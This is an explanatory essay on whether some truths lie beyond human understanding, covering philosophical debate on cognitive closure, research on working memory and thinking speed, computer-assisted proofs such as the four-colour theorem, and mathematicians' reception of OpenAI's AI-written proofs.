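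They think this may already have happened with quantum mechanics. Physicists can send photons, or particles of light, one at a time through a device with two routes to a detector. If they block either route, a quarter of the photons reach the detector. If they leave both open, none do. To predict this, they give each route a number called an amplitude, add up the amplitudes of the open routes and square the result. With amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, the probabilities for one route, the other route and both together are

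$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.$$

A teenager could check the arithmetic, but it is much harder to see how opening a second route could stop a photon from arriving. Saying that the photon takes both routes at once doesn't help much. Vlerick and Boudry cite a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that if you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't. Yet physicists can use its equations to describe very accurately what particles do.

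So a theory can defy intuition without being out of reach. McGinn's critics say he overlooks the possibility of having a true theory without being able to grasp it, but in 1989 he considered something very similar. He wrote that we might already know what explains consciousness and still feel baffled, because we know brains through perception and experiences through introspection. He rejected this because he thought the mystery would disappear if God handed us P, the property that explains consciousness, though that is only a guess about how we would feel. His argument about how scientists form concepts, whatever its faults, is also about whether we could arrive at P, not whether P would feel right.

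Vlerick and Boudry have a better objection, which is to McGinn's method. He claims that no science people could develop will explain consciousness, but he says very little about existing science. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in a review that anyone defending a claim about the outer limits of our powers should at least "take a peek" at the new concepts available.

Vlerick and Boudry consider the feeling of understanding irrelevant to whether science can succeed, which seems right if success means accurate theories. But if people had a true theory of consciousness that never made sense to them, many would say that they still didn't understand consciousness, and making sense of it may be what puzzled philosophers wanted. Nothing in Vlerick and Boudry's reply counts against Rees's expectation that people would learn that some things were true without understanding why.

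But ideas that seem strange can become intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry point out that people once found it just as strange that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill us and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Deutsch already thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense.

In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries says that we can completely understand the brain only if the knowledge is finite, we can get access to it and we can understand it. If each condition has a probability of 0.79, the probability of all three is 0.79³, or about 0.49. With 0.9 for each, it would be 0.73. These figures only illustrate how doubts add up. Humphries suggests that instead of seeking a complete understanding, neuroscientists could aim to predict the effects of treatments well enough to fix a brain that goes wrong. This might be enough for a patient,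 but prediction alone wouldn't give us even representational understanding, because someone can predict rain from an aching knee without any theory of the weather.

### Does being able to ask a question mean we can answer it?

Dennett also objected to the comparison between people and animals. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't ask what they are. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, so they aren't in the monkey's position.

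This is a reasonable objection to the analogy, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer. The mind in McGinn's gas example can ask why the pressure rises, and he thinks young children often appreciate problems they can't yet solve. But that mind is imaginary and children grow up, so McGinn has no clear example of a real creature that can ask a question but could never understand the answer.

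*On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) defends the analogy by separating closure that involves language from closure that doesn't, and argues that Dennett's objection doesn't affect the second kind. An animal might keep trying to get food out of a box whose latch it will never work out. It can't ask a question in words, but it seems to recognise a problem that it can't solve.

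Dennett's objection also gives us no evidence about questions that people can't ask. Any list of unsolved problems contains only those that somebody managed to formulate, so it would look the same whether there were no unaskable questions or a million. In the same way, a telephone survey would find that everyone had a telephone, however many people had none. At most, Dennett gives us some reason to be optimistic about consciousness and other problems we already know about.

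The physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks what we could ever find out about things we can't even conceive of. In an essay excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, he gives the example of his dog. He suspects it can't imagine that its food can is made from processed rock, or that machines produce the white lines it sees in the sky. The dog can see the can and the lines, and presumably doesn't feel that anything is missing.

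Wolpert thinks that human language is far more limited than people like to believe, and that mathematics may share its limits because people formulate it in language. For example, most numbers with endless decimal expansions have no description in any given language. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all the descriptions in a numbered list, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include all of these numbers. But the same would be true of an alien language if its descriptions were finite, and hardly anyone needs to know about a number that nobody can specify.

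### Could anyone test whether a truth is closed to us?

Solving a problem refutes the claim that people will never solve it. The philosopher John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter was beyond us, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. But the general claim that something is closed to us could still be true after any number of successes like this.

It is hard to confirm that a truth is closed to human minds. Even McGinn, who argues that humans cannot explain consciousness, calls our long failure to do so suggestive but not conclusive. Boudry and Vlerick (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, ask whether progress would stop abruptly at our limits or gradually slow down. If it slowed down, scientists might never be able to tell the limit from an ordinary hard problem.

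In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) ask believers in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination of thinking aids would bring us closer to a solution. This is a reasonable request, because such aids can change how people think as well as how much they can remember. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but as Vlerick says, Einstein used mathematics to overcome this supposed limit.

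Nobody could prove that a truth is closed to human minds by checking every combination of thinking aids one at a time. Thirty aids can be combined in over a billion ways, and people keep inventing more. A proof would need a general argument, like the one Turing used to prove his result about whether programs stop, and it would have to be based on a detailed theory of how people form concepts. McGinn sketched such a theory in 1993, proposing that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This describes geometry well, but Vlerick doubts that it describes sciences that rely heavily on statistics, such as epidemiology.

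Asier Arias Domínguez says in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (2019) that McGinn's thesis is an intuition, so nobody can refute it by attacking its premises. This seems too generous to McGinn. His 1989 paper makes specific claims about how scientists arrive at new concepts, and showing that those claims are false would remove most of his reason for thinking that consciousness is closed to us.

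Wolpert suggests that people might get past their limits by meeting an alien intelligence or building a computer that could investigate things its makers can't comprehend. Even then, it might be hard to tell whether there was an explanation we couldn't understand or no explanation at all, as with some moves in computer chess. Suppose the aliens taught a theory to their own students, who then used it to solve new problems, while human students failed to learn it for generations. That would be good evidence that the theory could be understood, but not by people. To find out whether brain size was the reason, the aliens would have to try teaching someone with a larger brain of the same design as ours.

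## Can notes and computers make up for the limits of human memory?

Notes and computers can make up for much of what people can't hold in mind. They help people understand something when they condense many details into a few ideas that a person can expand again, but help much less when they only supply an answer. Intelligence here means the ability to understand things. No standard test measures this ability directly, although laboratory tests do measure the limits on memory.

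David Deutsch's claim that technology can extend a person's speed and memory helps his argument only if the technology also lets the person understand more. A small brain only makes people slower if a notebook can give them the understanding they lack, but if a notebook gives only answers, brain size may limit what people can understand as well as how well they perform.

### How much can people hold in mind?

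In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory, the small store that people use while thinking, holds about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) argues that it holds about four, and that people reach seven only by rehearsing the items or grouping them. Experimenters can prevent this by having people keep repeating one word while the items appear, or by showing so many items at once that nobody has time to group them.

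Cowan counts in chunks, which are sets of things that a person strongly associates with one another and only weakly with whatever else they have in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are hard to remember as 12 separate items, but someone who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four chunks to remember. Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed number of chunks, and think that people forget because memories fade with time, not because memory runs out of room. Either way, people can't keep much in mind at once.

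Relating items is harder than holding them in memory. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defines the limit by the complexity of the relations a person can process, not by the number of items. Suppose fertiliser helps tomatoes more when the gardener waters them. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. If watering increases the fertiliser's effect more in sun than in shade, the interaction is three-way. When each variable has two settings, a three-way interaction involves 8 measurements, a four-way one 16 and a five-way one 32.

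In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. According to a blog post, *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), they were academics used to this type of data. Halford's employer, the University of Queensland (2005), reported that their confidence fell along with their performance. Halford warned that overloaded workers may switch to a simpler version of a task and make the wrong decision.

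The participants could see the data, so they failed because they couldn't relate the numbers, not because they forgot them. Writing information down won't remove that limit unless it also simplifies the problem.

### Do people think at 10 bits per second?

People also take in information slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit answers a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024 equally likely options. An expert typist, for example, copies two words a second. Each word has five letters, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is predictable, so the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

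Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. A blindfold Rubik's cube champion studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second (65 / 5.5) before he began solving it. Across a dozen activities, Zheng and Meister's figures range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of 0s and 1s to 30–50 for recognising objects, so ten is a typical value rather than a strict limit.

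At that rate, someone reading day and night would need about 25 years to take in one gigabyte. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned at full speed for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the tens of terabytes that the brain's synapses could store. If they are right, people run out of time long before they fill their memory. Notebooks would then help mainly by keeping details exact and easy to find. A brain with more storage but the same intake wouldn't learn much more.

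The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip (Zimmer, 2024). He accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, but said that including these signals would make the estimate vastly higher.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a few words can convey a great deal when two people already share a language and a lot of knowledge. If one mathematician asks another, "Does the usual proof work here?", the answer "no" carries at most one bit, but it may bring to mind everything they both know about the usual proof. The 10-bit figure measures how quickly people choose between possibilities, not how much they understand about the one they choose.

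Zheng and Meister expect that people with brain implants would still communicate with computers at about 10 bits per second. Jiang is more cautious, because nobody has measured whether a faster stream of thought exists inside the brain. If none exists, speeding up human thinking will be harder than Deutsch supposes.

### How did a runner remember 80 digits?

K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that a student they called SF had increased the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. The researchers read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order.

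According to *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), SF explained on the fourth day that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he improved sharply because he had started to treat the digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits couldn't be a time, he used ages and dates, so 1943 became "near the end of World War II".

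Turning many items into one in this way is called chunking. Chunking wasn't enough by itself, because 80 digits in groups of four still make 20 chunks. SF also learned a fixed plan for arranging the groups, which let him retrieve them from long-term memory. At first he remembered almost nothing after an hour's session, but eventually he could recall over 90% of the digits he had heard.

He could still remember only about seven random consonants, so the practice evidently hadn't enlarged his working memory in general. Chase and Ericsson later proposed that working memory expands with skill, because experts can retrieve what they need from long-term memory almost at once. This fits Cowan's limit if each chunk contains more. But an expert has to build new chunks for each subject, whereas someone born with a larger working memory would presumably have an advantage in all of them.

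SF's trick also didn't help him understand the digits, since they had nothing to do with running. Chess masters, who also remember in chunks, can reproduce nearly all of a position's 32 pieces after seeing it for five seconds, while a beginner remembers three or four. The masters' chunks are more useful than SF's because a master who recognises a group of pieces may also know how to attack it.

### What does notation add?

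Good notation can change the steps a problem requires. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether sunlight changes how much watering changes the effect of fertiliser. Most people would have to read that question twice. The table gives the harvest in kilograms per plant.

| Conditions | No fertiliser | Fertiliser | Gain from fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, watered | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Sun, dry | 3 | 4 | 1 |
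| Shade, watered | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Shade, dry | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the sun, watering raises the gain from 1 to 4 kilograms, a difference of 3. In the shade, it raises the gain from 1 to 2, a difference of 1. Watering therefore adds 2 kilograms more in the sun than in the shade. The gardener worked this out by comparing only two numbers at a time.

The same method works for five variables. There are 32 harvests, and the gardener needs

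$$16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31$$

subtractions. A patient 12-year-old could do them all and correctly measure a five-way interaction, the kind that defeated the academics when they had only graphs. But the child might have no idea what the final number meant.

Names can reduce the number of things someone has to relate at once. If the gardener calls the extra gain from watering the "water boost", the original question becomes "Is the water boost bigger in the sun?", which relates only two things. But a name also hides the details it stands for. A driver can treat speed as a single number, but has to think about distance and time again to work out how speed changes if the same journey takes twice as long.

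People inherit most such names and symbols from earlier generations as part of their culture, so hardly anyone has to invent them alone.

### Does the person understand, or the person and the pencil?

Without the table, the gardener might not be able to answer the question. One could therefore say that the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together, and shows little about what a human mind can understand. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would accept the first claim. In 1998 they imagined a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. On that view, a person's limits depend on their equipment as well as their brain.

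The objection is more convincing when the equipment does more of the work. Someone using a pencil still has to think through every step, while a computer may do almost all of the steps itself. A person who types in a question and copies down the answer hasn't necessarily understood anything.

The reply is that people always rely on compressed summaries to understand things, even without written notes. Deutsch's account of a boiling kettle, for example, leaves out the molecules. If people could understand only what fits into working memory at once, nobody would understand a car, a novel or most of mathematics.

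Summaries can also cover a lot of material. If a set of notes starts with four ideas, and each idea expands into four more at every level, the tenth level contains 4<sup>10</sup> details, or just over a million. The reader still never has to consider more than four items together.

Summaries work only if people can safely ignore the details left out. A mechanic can usually fix the steering without thinking about the pistons. But in a five-way interaction, the effect of each variable can depend on all the others, so leaving one out may give the wrong answer. A mind that could relate ten variables at once might immediately see some things that people could only calculate. People could still have an accurate account of those things, but it might never make intuitive sense to them.

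A fair test of understanding is whether someone can use their notes to answer questions that the notes don't already answer. Copying down an answer wouldn't pass this test. If the gardener can predict what a cloudy summer will do, or spot a mistake in a neighbour's table, it seems reasonable to say that the gardener understands, even if they need notes to do it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about a similar case since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, as long as each country is in one piece.

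The outline of the proof is short. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map contains one of these arrangements and needs five colours, some smaller map needs five as well. So the smallest such map can't exist, which means that no map needs five colours.

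A person can understand this outline, but the computer had to check the arrangements. Some of them are surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, and there are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring with four colours, even if colourings that differ only by swapping colours count as one. By comparison, a proof that five colours are always enough fits on about a page, and a student who has read it can explain why it works.

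In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues simplified the proof by reducing the list to 633 arrangements, though they still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version and confirmed all of it with a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. The theorem is now very unlikely to be false. But neither version gives a short reason why all the arrangements work, and there may not be one.

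Computers aren't the only cause of this problem. Mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, mostly by hand. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors, and few people, if any, have read all of it. The understanding of this proof is spread across many people.

The four-colour theorem partly passes the test. Mathematicians can explain the proof's strategy, and they have improved the proof and used its methods on other problems. But they have to trust the computer's work on the individual arrangements or repeat it.

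### Can mathematicians understand OpenAI's proofs?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI says the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 14 years to check them all.

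Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. When Lean accepts a proof, people can be very confident that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the manuscript. If nobody can follow the proof, people will know that the result is true without understanding why, as Martin Rees expected.

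Many of the other results are less certain. OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found these problems itself. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

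It is too early to know how much of this work mathematicians will understand. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. But a badly written proof isn't necessarily too difficult for people to understand. Free Press Journal notes that humans edited a manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, to make it more readable. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops on understanding major results of this kind.

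An earlier proof is better evidence, because mathematicians have had more time to study it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved his conjecture about the answer. OpenAI had previously claimed to have solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the mathematician Thomas Bloom revealed that its model had only found solutions that others had already published. This time, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom put his name to a paper confirming the result.

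OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published about three months later, says the disproof has already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so. But if other mathematicians have built on the proof's ideas, they must have understood at least some of them. This fits the view that machines may find explanations that people missed but can still learn.

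One success is weak evidence about the other results, because mathematicians tend to build on the proofs they can follow. Proofs that Lean has accepted but good mathematicians still can't explain after years of trying would be more informative. Some might have no short explanation. Others might have one that requires relating more things at once than people can, in which case a larger working memory might help.
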